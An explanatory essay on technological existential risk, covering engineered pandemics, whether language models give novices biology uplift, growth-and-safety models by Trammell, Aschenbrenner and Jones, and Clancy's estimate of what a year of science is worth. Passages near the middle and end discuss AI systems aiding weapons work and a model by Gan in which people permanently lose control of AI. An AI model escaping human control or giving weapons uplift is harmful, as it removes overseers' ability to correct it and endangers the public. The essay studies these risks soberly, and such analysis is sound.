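The author counts are a weak guide to E. Someone can be listed on a genetics paper for analysing the statistics or recruiting the patients, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. The technique that would make them dangerous is also hypothetical. But the search does establish that many people already have relevant training, so E could rise quickly if such a technique appeared. If E grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

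Sotos also assumes that the first use always ends civilisation. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which each attack kills about half the population. The model starts with 10 billion people, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a disease, and humanity lasts 8,000 years on average. Attacks are frequent at first, but each one reduces the number of possible attackers, and the survivors have time to multiply before the next. Most people in the model die in disasters that humanity survives. The many-actors calculation gives the chance of an existential catastrophe only if one attack is enough to cause it.

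### Knowledge and hands-on skill

N is the number of people who could carry out an attack, which may be much smaller than the number who could understand the research behind it. Whether knowledge alone would be enough, as Joy feared, depends on how much practical skill an attack requires.

Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with plenty of money and scientifically trained members, is the best-known test case. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its anthrax turned out to match a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, though the cult had hoped to kill far more.

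Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, thinks failures like this are typical. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she argues that much of the necessary skill is tacit, so people have to learn it by working alongside others rather than from written instructions. Even in the Soviet Union's huge programme, scientists struggled to repeat at one site what colleagues had achieved at another. Secrecy makes the skill harder to acquire, because a group hiding from the police cannot easily recruit experts, ask for advice or let its members compare notes. If she is right, publishing a dangerous result adds fewer people to N than the number who read it.

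Aum Shinrikyo is only one group, though, and some of its failures came from its own poor decisions, so a more careful group might have done better with the same knowledge. Companies also keep turning laboratory skills into products that anyone can buy. And the need for hands-on skill doesn't stop someone who already has it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

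### Whether AI can replace the skill

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions and suggest what went wrong when an experiment fails, so they might give beginners the help they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without a teacher on ordinary laboratory tasks that represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

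Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed it. The result does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

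Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

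The models helped least when participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, because they often gave wrong answers that a beginner could not spot. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. This supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But more than half of the participants without language models managed cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on a mentor, so some tacit skills may be less of a barrier than they seem.

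Nine beginners completed the core sequence in eight weeks, which matters for N. But they had help that an attacker would not. Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the work, and did not ask them to combine the steps into one project. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how many beginners could do the whole job alone.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported the company's own tests of a language model that has two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model falls short of the company's next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5, which lacks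 some of the safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. Fable 5, the public version, blocks high-risk biology requests, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners.

Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its judgement about well-resourced attackers does not contradict the trial, which tested beginners. A beginner who learns to do the work adds one to N. A group with money and trained scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo had, may already count towards N, and a better model raises s, the chance that its attempt succeeds. The help that Anthropic describes could therefore matter even if beginners gain little. The company has since trained a more capable model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement, with stronger restrictions on the public version.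 Such restrictions keep N down only while every company with an equally capable model applies them.

### Attack and defence

Research also gives defenders new abilities, so the value of s depends on which side gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both cases, they find that extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

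A simplified software example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find any one of them. The defenders repair every flaw they find, so the attackers can use only the flaws the defenders missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws attackers can use |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
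| 99% | 0.1 |

At first, better searching helps attackers, because most of the flaws they find are unrepaired. Later, defenders find nearly all the flaws, and attackers have few left to use.

It is uncertain whether biology works the same way. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas even the Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. Sotos adds that viruses can vary in so many ways that defenders might never run out of flaws to repair, and that a government might have the right defence but fail to use it in time. Disinfecting the air avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to identify the germ first.

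The two sides may also invest at different rates. Governments can spend far more on defence than any cult can spend on an attack, but a cult can use published research without paying for it. If Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies to biology, a modest increase in research on both sides could make the world more dangerous, even though a much larger increase would make it safer.

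## Whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period

If research makes the world more dangerous before it makes it safer, people could either slow it down or speed it up to get through the dangerous period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for speeding it up, because faster progress leaves less time for a disaster to happen at each stage. It also makes people richer sooner, so that they will pay more for safety. Most objections concern whether the real world meets the argument's conditions, rather than the mathematics.

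### Less time at each level of technology

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write A for the level of technology and δ for the hazard rate at that level. The chance of long-term survival is still e^(−X), with cumulative risk now written as

X = ∫ δ dt

Technology never goes backwards in this model, so humanity passes through each level once. That makes X a sum over levels of technology as well as over years. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there:

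X = ∫ (δ ÷ speed) dA

Speed here means how much technology advances in a year. If people move through every level of technology twice as fast, they spend half as long at each, and X halves. This holds even when the next level is more dangerous than the present one, because people will have to pass through it anyway.

For example, suppose humanity must get through three stages to reach a level of technology that makes it safe. The yearly risk is 0.1% in the first stage, 0.4% in the second and 0.2% in the third. At normal speed each stage lasts 50 years, so X, the sum of the yearly risks, is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35. At double speed each stage lasts 25 years, so X is 0.175.

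| Chance of catastrophe | Normal speed | Double speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Within 100 years | 22% | 16% |
| Ever | 30% | 16% |

On the faster path, people reach the most dangerous stage after 25 years instead of 50, and for about 80 years the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is higher than at normal speed. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a reader noticed the same pattern in the draft's graphs, where faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first hundred years. The reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually look 20 to 100 years ahead. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore oppose an acceleration that someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival would welcome.

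If the cumulative hazard X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speedup can't change that. A permanent speedup sometimes can, if the hazard rate δ is falling but too slowly to keep X finite. For example, suppose δ is 1 ÷ A. X is infinite if A grows as 1 + t, where t is time, but if A grows as (1 + t)², X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%.

Stopping progress, on the other hand, would keep the hazard rate at its present level forever. Going backwards would not help much either. A disaster that returned the world to the technology of 1924 might make it safer for a while, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

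A participant in another online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspected that the argument for hurrying fails if the peak of danger ahead is high enough. The height of the peak matters to this argument only if people could stop before reaching it. If today's risk were only 1 in 100,000 a year, halting technology for a thousand years would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, compared with 16% for crossing the three stages at double speed. A million-year halt would almost certainly end in catastrophe, but people could instead spend a few centuries improving their treaties and safeguards and then resume progress. The simple model leaves out this option, because in that model a world never gets safer while its technology is halted.

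### Why richer people might choose more safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Aschenbrenner proposed one in a 2019 draft. Society can develop technology that raises consumption or technology that improves safety. While people are poor, they mostly choose consumption, and the risk grows with the economy. As they get richer, they care more about staying alive and less about buying more things, so they move resources into safety and the risk starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rose and then fell as countries developed.

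In *Securing posterity*, a version of the argument for general readers published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that people already give up far more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier version of Clancy's report, suggests the rapid growth of research on alternative energy as another possible example. Both examples concern dangers people could already see, so they are weaker evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

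Trammell and Aschenbrenner later replaced the draft's model with a simpler one. The level of technology, A, is now also the most that people could consume. A single planner, who stands for a well-run world government, decides what fraction of this they may actually consume. The fraction is x, which lies between 0 and 1, so consumption is C = A × x. The rest is the price of safety. Some of it might pay for disease surveillance, and some might be income that people lose because the planner has banned a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

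δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger.
- α measures how quickly technology adds to the danger if policy stays the same. If α is 1, doubling A doubles the hazard rate.
- β measures how well restraint works. If β is 2, halving x cuts the hazard rate to a quarter.

The model requires β to be larger than α. Suppose technology doubles while consumption stays the same, so that x halves. The doubling of technology multiplies the hazard rate by 2^α, and the halving of x divides it by 2^β. If α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard rate halves, so people can become safer without becoming poorer. If β were smaller than α, the danger would grow even if people spent every gain from technology on safety. They could then survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

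How much safety the planner chooses also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The value of one more dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. If γ is 1.5, doubling everyone's consumption reduces the value of the next dollar by nearly two-thirds. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, however rich people become.

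The planner weighs two effects of letting people consume 1% more. The benefit is proportional to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). The cost is a hazard rate that is β% higher, which puts the whole future at greater risk. If v is the value of that future, the best policy balances the two:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

At first the benefit is larger than the cost even when x is 1, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually the two become equal, and from then on the planner restrains consumption. What happens next depends on γ.

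- If γ is above 1, v levels off, because the value of consumption has a ceiling. C keeps growing, so C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, and δ must shrink with it. The hazard rate falls exponentially and X is finite.
- If γ is exactly 1, v grows steadily and the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1 ÷ t. That is too slow, since 1 ÷ t added up over all future time is infinite.
- If γ is below 1, v grows as fast as the benefit of consumption does, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero.

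In this model, humanity can therefore survive only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from research on the wider economy. One of the estimates they cite is based on how people's working hours respond to their wages, and choosing how much to work is very different from making a choice about human extinction.

### What a ten-year leap is worth

To illustrate the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assume that technology grows 2% a year. They set α to 1 and β to 2, and choose δ̄ so that the risk today is about 0.1% a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. In the simulation, the risk keeps rising for about 25 more years and then falls, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

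They picked the values partly to make the peak easy to see on a graph, so its date is not a forecast. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, taking about 170 years to halve. Potential consumption then grows at 2% a year and actual consumption at 0.8%, because people give up a growing share of what they could consume.

Now suppose technology jumps ahead by ten years overnight. Humanity skips the risk it would have faced in those years, which starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year:

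0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 0.011

X falls by 0.011, which multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011. The chance therefore rises from 65% to about 65.7%.

A change of 0.7 points is large when humanity's future is at stake, but advancing all the world's technology by ten years is far beyond the power of any funder. A safety measure that permanently lowered the hazard rate by 2.6% of its value, for example from 0.1% to 0.0974% a year, would do as much good. So even if the model is right, targeted safety work is the better choice wherever a modest lasting reduction is cheaper than a decade of progress.

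Faster growth can also help because a planner who expects it sees the future as more valuable, which makes protecting it worth a larger sacrifice today. The overnight jump doesn't show this effect, because growth afterwards continues at its old rate.

### When the danger comes from inventing

A world that worries about new inventions more than existing ones needs a different formula. To cover transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed as well as on the level of technology:

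δ = δ̄ × A^α × speed^ζ × x^β

The parameter ζ (zeta) measures how sharply the danger at any moment rises as progress speeds up. Faster progress also shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which by itself lowers cumulative risk. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed of progress multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Hazard rate when speed doubles | Cumulative risk when speed doubles |
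| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubles |

Faster progress makes the world safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. Nobody has measured ζ. It would be above 1 if laboratories in a hurry skipped their checks or started the next experiment before they understood the last one.

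Faster progress is safer when a planner responds to the danger. Faster invention raises the hazard rate, the planner responds by spending more on safety, and one safety measure may cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, protects people however many laboratories are at work, although each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Once the planner is already restraining consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the formula exaggerates this effect.

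### Jones and the case for stopping

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, had already studied the case where ζ is exactly 1. In the "Russian roulette" model in *Life and Growth* (2016), each advance in technology has some chance of killing everyone. Faster progress doesn't change the danger from a given number of advances, but it makes a fatal one come sooner. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* contains the same observation about Bostrom's urn of inventions.

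Stopping does lower the danger, because the later pulls never happen. Jones finds that when γ is above 1, the planner should eventually stop. The table illustrates why, using an example in which each new technology makes everyone ten times richer but might kill them all. Consumption is measured in multiples of the level at which life is only just worth living, and the table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

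| Consumption rises | If γ is 1 | If γ is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 10 to 100 | 50% | 9% |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 33% | 0.9% |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 25% | 0.09% |

When γ is 2, consumption of 10 gives people 90% of the maximum wellbeing that consumption can provide, and 100 gives them 99%. If each technology carried a 0.5% chance of extinction, people should accept the first two and refuse the third. When γ is 1, they should accept all three.

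Jones applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). According to the *Faster, please!* newsletter article *AI acceleration*, he concludes that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because the benefit and the possible loss are then both years of life. Someone with twenty years to live might accept a small chance of dying now in return for another forty.

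The same assumption about γ therefore leads to opposite advice. In both Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, people who already have nearly everything useful that money can buy care a great deal about safety. They become safer by advancing past existing technologies if those pose most of the danger, but by stopping if most of it comes from the next invention. The advice depends on how much danger would remain after a stop.

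### The speed that minimises risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on this question in the December 2025 version of their paper. In the December 2024 version, they asked whether acceleration lowers cumulative risk and treated transition risk as a complication. In the later version, they look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk, and they criticise earlier work for assuming that a world without growth is perfectly safe. They conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

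A passage from the new version appears in 2PM's *Strategy*, an article on a business website. According to the passage, if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, going faster increases transition risk but reduces state risk. The safest speed is then finite, and it is above zero as long as any state risk exists.

As a simplified case, suppose that humanity would need 100 years at today's speed of progress to reach safety, and that ζ is 2, so doubling the speed makes annual transition risk four times as high.

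| State risk per year | Transition risk per year at today's speed | Safest speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | Twice today's |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Today's |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | Half today's |

In the last row, X is 0.5 at today's speed. At half speed the journey takes 200 years, but transition risk drops to 0.1% a year, and X falls to 0.4. Slowing down makes the world safer in this case, although stopping would still be fatal eventually.

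The paper's result rules out a permanent halt as the safest course in a world that already has dangerous technology and is not becoming safer in other ways. But the safest speed may still be slower than the present one, and people would need estimates of both kinds of risk and of ζ to know whether to speed up or slow down. 2PM nevertheless reads the paper as a warning to executives against caution, and claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions".

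### When safeguards keep to their own timetable

Speeding up technology also helps less if the protections against it don't speed up too. In the fixed-schedule case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct, the hazard rate is δ = A × x. This time x does not respond to technology or wealth. It stands for policies and protective tools that improve at a fixed rate, with x = (1 + t)^−2. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, then

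X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt

This comes to 1 ÷ (1 − k) when k is below 1, and it is infinite when k is 1 or more.

| Growth of dangerous technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| (1 + t)^0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| (1 + t)^0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| (1 + t)^1.5 | Infinite | 0 |

Even in the last row, the hazard rate falls every year, but too slowly. The first row, which is an addition to their example, reverses their usual conclusion. When safeguards improve by themselves, it is safest to stop developing dangerous technology.

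Real safeguards fall somewhere between this example and the case of the planner who adjusts everything at once. Clinical trials, treaty negotiations and legislation take time however fast biologists work. But better science can speed up some protective work, such as vaccine design.

The difference is easy to see with AI, because the changes could happen within a few years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Half of the risk comes from using powerful systems and half from building stronger ones.

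Gan first supposes that safety research achieves nothing. Under that assumption, a rule that cuts the share of computing power for research on stronger AI from 50% to 7.7% lengthens the 18 months to 30. The company takes the same steps but spends longer on each one, so the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, which supports the argument for hurrying.

The result is very different if safety research works. Gan assumes that a month of it, at the company's usual level of effort, removes about 8% of the danger. The company could spend a year on nothing but safety research and then follow its original timetable, using its spare computing power for more safety work. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if the research were only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Development would still take 30 months, so the gain comes entirely from how the company uses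 the extra time.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and Gan describes the scenario's figures as judgements. But the example shows why the argument about wealth has little bearing on the speed of AI. Thirty months is too short for people to grow rich and change their priorities. *Faster, please!* nevertheless cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to support the view that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. The paper's basic result covers balanced acceleration, not speeding up AI alone.

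### Rivals instead of a planner

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, argued in response to Aschenbrenner's draft that the danger comes from rivalry, not poverty. A planner who looked after the whole world would never have built nuclear arsenals, since there would have been nobody to threaten. Countries built them because they feared one another, and they would have had the same reason if everyone had been ten times richer. Wealth can even make an arms race worse by paying for more weapons.

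The first of two problems is that each country ignores most of the harm it might do to others. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and each counts only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With the values in the example above, and the same value for the future, each would accept a hazard rate about six times as high as the planner would. Growing richer would still eventually reduce the risk, because the countries value their own survival.

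The other problem is fear of losing. A government that expects to be conquered if it falls behind may see a dangerous weapon as the safer choice, and extra wealth doesn't remove that fear. Gan's company has the same problem. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped, so the company can't extend its safety work for as long as it likes.

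Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result about policy assumes policy is good. They reply that slowing down makes the world safer only if policy fails severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that the present failure is severe, and that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes even by the standards of people who care mostly about the near future. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million on work specifically on existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of what people give up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and all the work that also prevents smaller disasters. The disagreement is partly about whether bad policy will last. A treaty between rivals could make Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model fit the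 world much better, but economic growth alone would not produce one.

The planner must also remain in charge. If people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, because doing so is efficient or because their competitors do, their growing wish for safety may no longer affect what happens.

### Whether restraint would work

David Thorstad has a different doubt. According to *Summary*, an online outline of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument that the time of perils will end. But in the early model the danger came from consumption, whereas he thinks the most worrying risks come from technology. Consuming less would not necessarily make a society safer from an engineered virus.

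Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they answer him with their newer model, and they partly do. In that model, technology raises the hazard rate directly, through A^α, even if consumption stays the same. But the planner can still reduce the danger only by giving up consumption, and the assumption that β > α guarantees that this will work. If technology doubles, people can always spend the gains on safety and end up better protected than before.

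This is plausible for pollution, since a factory can install a filter, but less certain for knowledge. Once a dangerous technique is public, a government can spend a fortune on restricting it and still miss one person who knows how to use it. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, police spending might not keep pace with the number of people able to build a bomb. Cheap, general defences such as clean indoor air would be evidence for a high β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a value of β for their example rather than estimating it from the history of dangerous technologies. Thorstad complains that people merely assert that safety will eventually outpace risk, and this claim is still an assumption in their example, made through the value of β.

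### When the end comes sooner too

Faster progress can also do harm without changing the chance of eventual catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year today, but the next level of technology would raise it permanently to 0.5%. Catastrophe is eventually certain in either case, but humanity would last another 1,000 years on average if it stayed at today's level and 200 if it moved to the next level tomorrow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life in this way when γ is below 1.

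Toby Ord raises the same concern in Forethought's essay on advancing progress, arguing that humanity loses a year if a fatal invention arrives a year earlier. Similarly, playing Russian roulette faster doesn't change the total danger, but the people it kills die sooner. However, faster progress also makes those who live before the disaster rich and healthy earlier.

Ord does not rule out that haste can help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit him and Bostrom with noticing informally that people in a temporary time of perils have reason to get through it quickly. The two arguments apply to different futures. Speed improves the chance of survival if the danger is temporary and comes mostly from technologies that already exist. If a catastrophe is certain whatever people do, they gain from faster progress only if its benefits before the end are worth more than the years they lose.

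## What a year of science is worth against forecast catastrophe

The growth models treat technology as a single quantity, so a funder cannot use them to judge whether next year's discoveries will do more good than harm. Clancy tries to measure the good and the harm in the same units by comparing the world as it is with one where science pauses for a year. The pause leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy, but it also delays the danger of engineered pandemics by a year. If people gain more from the delay than they lose in income and health, that year of science does more harm than good.

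The pause is a thought experiment, but a practical decision depended on the answer. Clancy ran a programme at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that funds ways to make science more effective, and some people there worried that it might do harm. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that after a bad result the money might have gone to an unrelated cause or to helping scientists choose their projects more wisely, but that he would not have tried to obstruct science. He also explained the programme's appeal with a calculation. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If $1 billion a year could make that spending 10% more productive (a figure he made up), and each dollar of science does $70 worth of good, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion a year.

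### A parent's choice

Clancy begins with a parent who wants a child and a grandchild to have good lives. The child will be born just as engineered pandemics become possible. From then on, everyone faces an extra chance, d, of dying each year. The parent cannot prevent this, but can pause science to delay it by a year.

Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger, with a chance d of dying and losing a lifetime of value U. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so another U would be lost. The expected loss from the year of science is therefore 2dU.

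Only the grandchild benefits, because discoveries take decades to spread.

- **Income.** A year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. Wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, on a scale where a year of healthy life today is worth 2. The gain is therefore 0.0025 ÷ 2, or 0.125%.
- **Health.** World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of the rise, or 0.19 years, which lengthens a life by 0.261%.

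The parent has no reason to prefer either choice when

2 × d × U = (0.00125 + 0.00261) × U

This gives a d of 0.193%, or about 0.2%, so the parent should pause science only if engineered pandemics would kill more than about one person in 500 every year. Clancy doubts that either gain is less than half or more than double his estimate, so he puts the break-even point between 0.1% and 0.4%.

If the parent also cares about a great-grandchild, three lives are at risk and two people benefit, so the break-even point rises to 0.26%. Counting later generations favours science in this example, provided its benefits last.

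### Slow benefits and a fast danger

Clancy's fuller models include the delays between a discovery and its benefits. He estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a useful technology in a rich country and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, so the danger might arrive long before the benefits. In his main case, the danger begins in 15 years.

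He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer predict anything. Very advanced AI or a nuclear war could cause this. At that rate, present trends have only a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years that a discovery needs to benefit the average person, which greatly weakens the case for science.

Clancy models health in two ways. In the simpler version, a one-year pause permanently lowers population growth slightly, and the break-even d is about 0.15%. In the more realistic version, the number of births stays the same, medical progress gradually slows as more people live to 120, and the break-even d is about 0.13%. The two versions differ much more on the value of science. In the simpler version, if engineered pandemics posed no threat, a dollar spent on science would do 331 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. In the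 more realistic version, it would do 69 times as much.

### What the forecasters expected

The estimates of danger come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran for four months and had 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were subject experts.

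Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, everyone saw what other groups had concluded and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

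The table gives the median chance that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered disease, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered disease, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural disease, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural disease, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Clancy makes three adjustments to get from these figures to d. First, he allows for the possibility that some participants gave low figures for 2100 because they expected AI to transform the world, or something else to destroy it, before then. This raises the experts' figure from 10.25% to 14.6%. Second, he assumes that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic jumps once, in about 2037 or 2038. The superforecasters' answers fit a jump from 0.04% to 0.08%, and the experts' fit a rough tripling from 0.18%.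 Third, he assumes a death toll of 2% of humanity for the smaller pandemics, 20% for those that kill more than a tenth, and 100% for those that cause extinction.

The extra chance of dying is 0.0021% a year based on the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% based on the experts'. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to repeating the 2021 Covid-19 death toll about every 50 years, and the experts' to repeating it about every three.

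Even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even point. In the realistic health model, the experts' figure lowers the return on a dollar of science from 69 times the cash gift to 48 times, and the superforecasters' figure lowers it only to 68 times. In the simpler model, deaths alone would justify a pause only if engineered diseases killed people at a rate equal to half of humanity about every 320 years.

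Nearly 60% of the experts' 0.0385% average (about 0.0229 percentage points) comes from the chance that a single pandemic kills everyone. The calculation so far has treated deaths from extinction like any others, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

### Counting the future

To include that loss, Clancy needs a value for the future beyond the point where present trends stop being a guide. His unit is one year of present world welfare, meaning a year of healthy life at today's average income for each of the 8 billion people alive. Call the value of that later future V. Leaving out a correction of about 1% or less, a year of science is worth having if

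benefit of the year > chance of extinction in one extra year of danger × V

His returns for the realistic health model imply a benefit of about 0.0303 years of present world welfare, or 11 days, on the superforecasters' answers. Those answers also imply a 0.00016% yearly chance of extinction, or 1 in 625,000, so the break-even value of V is 0.0303 ÷ 0.0000016, or about 19,000 years. On the experts' answers, the benefit is about 8 days and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.02286%, or roughly 1 in 4,400, so the break-even value falls to about 95 years.

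| Forecast | Break-even V, realistic health | Break-even V, simpler health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 19,000 years | 91,000 years |
| Experts | 95 years | 472 years |

If the future is worth more than the figure in the table, people should prefer the pause.

On this scale, someone ten times richer than today's average gets about 2.2 times as much wellbeing from a year, so fewer than 9,000 calendar years at that income could provide 19,000 years of welfare. Many economists also discount the future, counting each year for slightly less than the one before. Tom Davidson used a discount rate of 0.2% in an earlier study for Open Philanthropy. If incomes grow by 1% a year and the population stays constant, that rate makes the future worth about 1,750 years, which would justify pausing science if the experts are right but not if the superforecasters are. At 1.1%, the lowest rate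 in guidance the US government issued in 2023, the future is worth about 130 years, and only the experts' forecast combined with the realistic health model would justify a pause.

For anyone who values the future at between about 500 and 19,000 years of present welfare, whether science should continue therefore depends on which forecast they accept. People who care only about their grandchildren would continue science on either forecast, while those who take space settlement seriously might pause it on either. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a population a billion times today's, lasting a billion years, is worth a million years of present welfare, though many people would reasonably hesitate to let such a tiny chance decide the question.

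### Whose forecast to believe

Clancy thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that participants who were good at predicting other people's answers, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments, expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. But people with conventional opinions may find it easier to guess what others think, even if those opinions are wrong.

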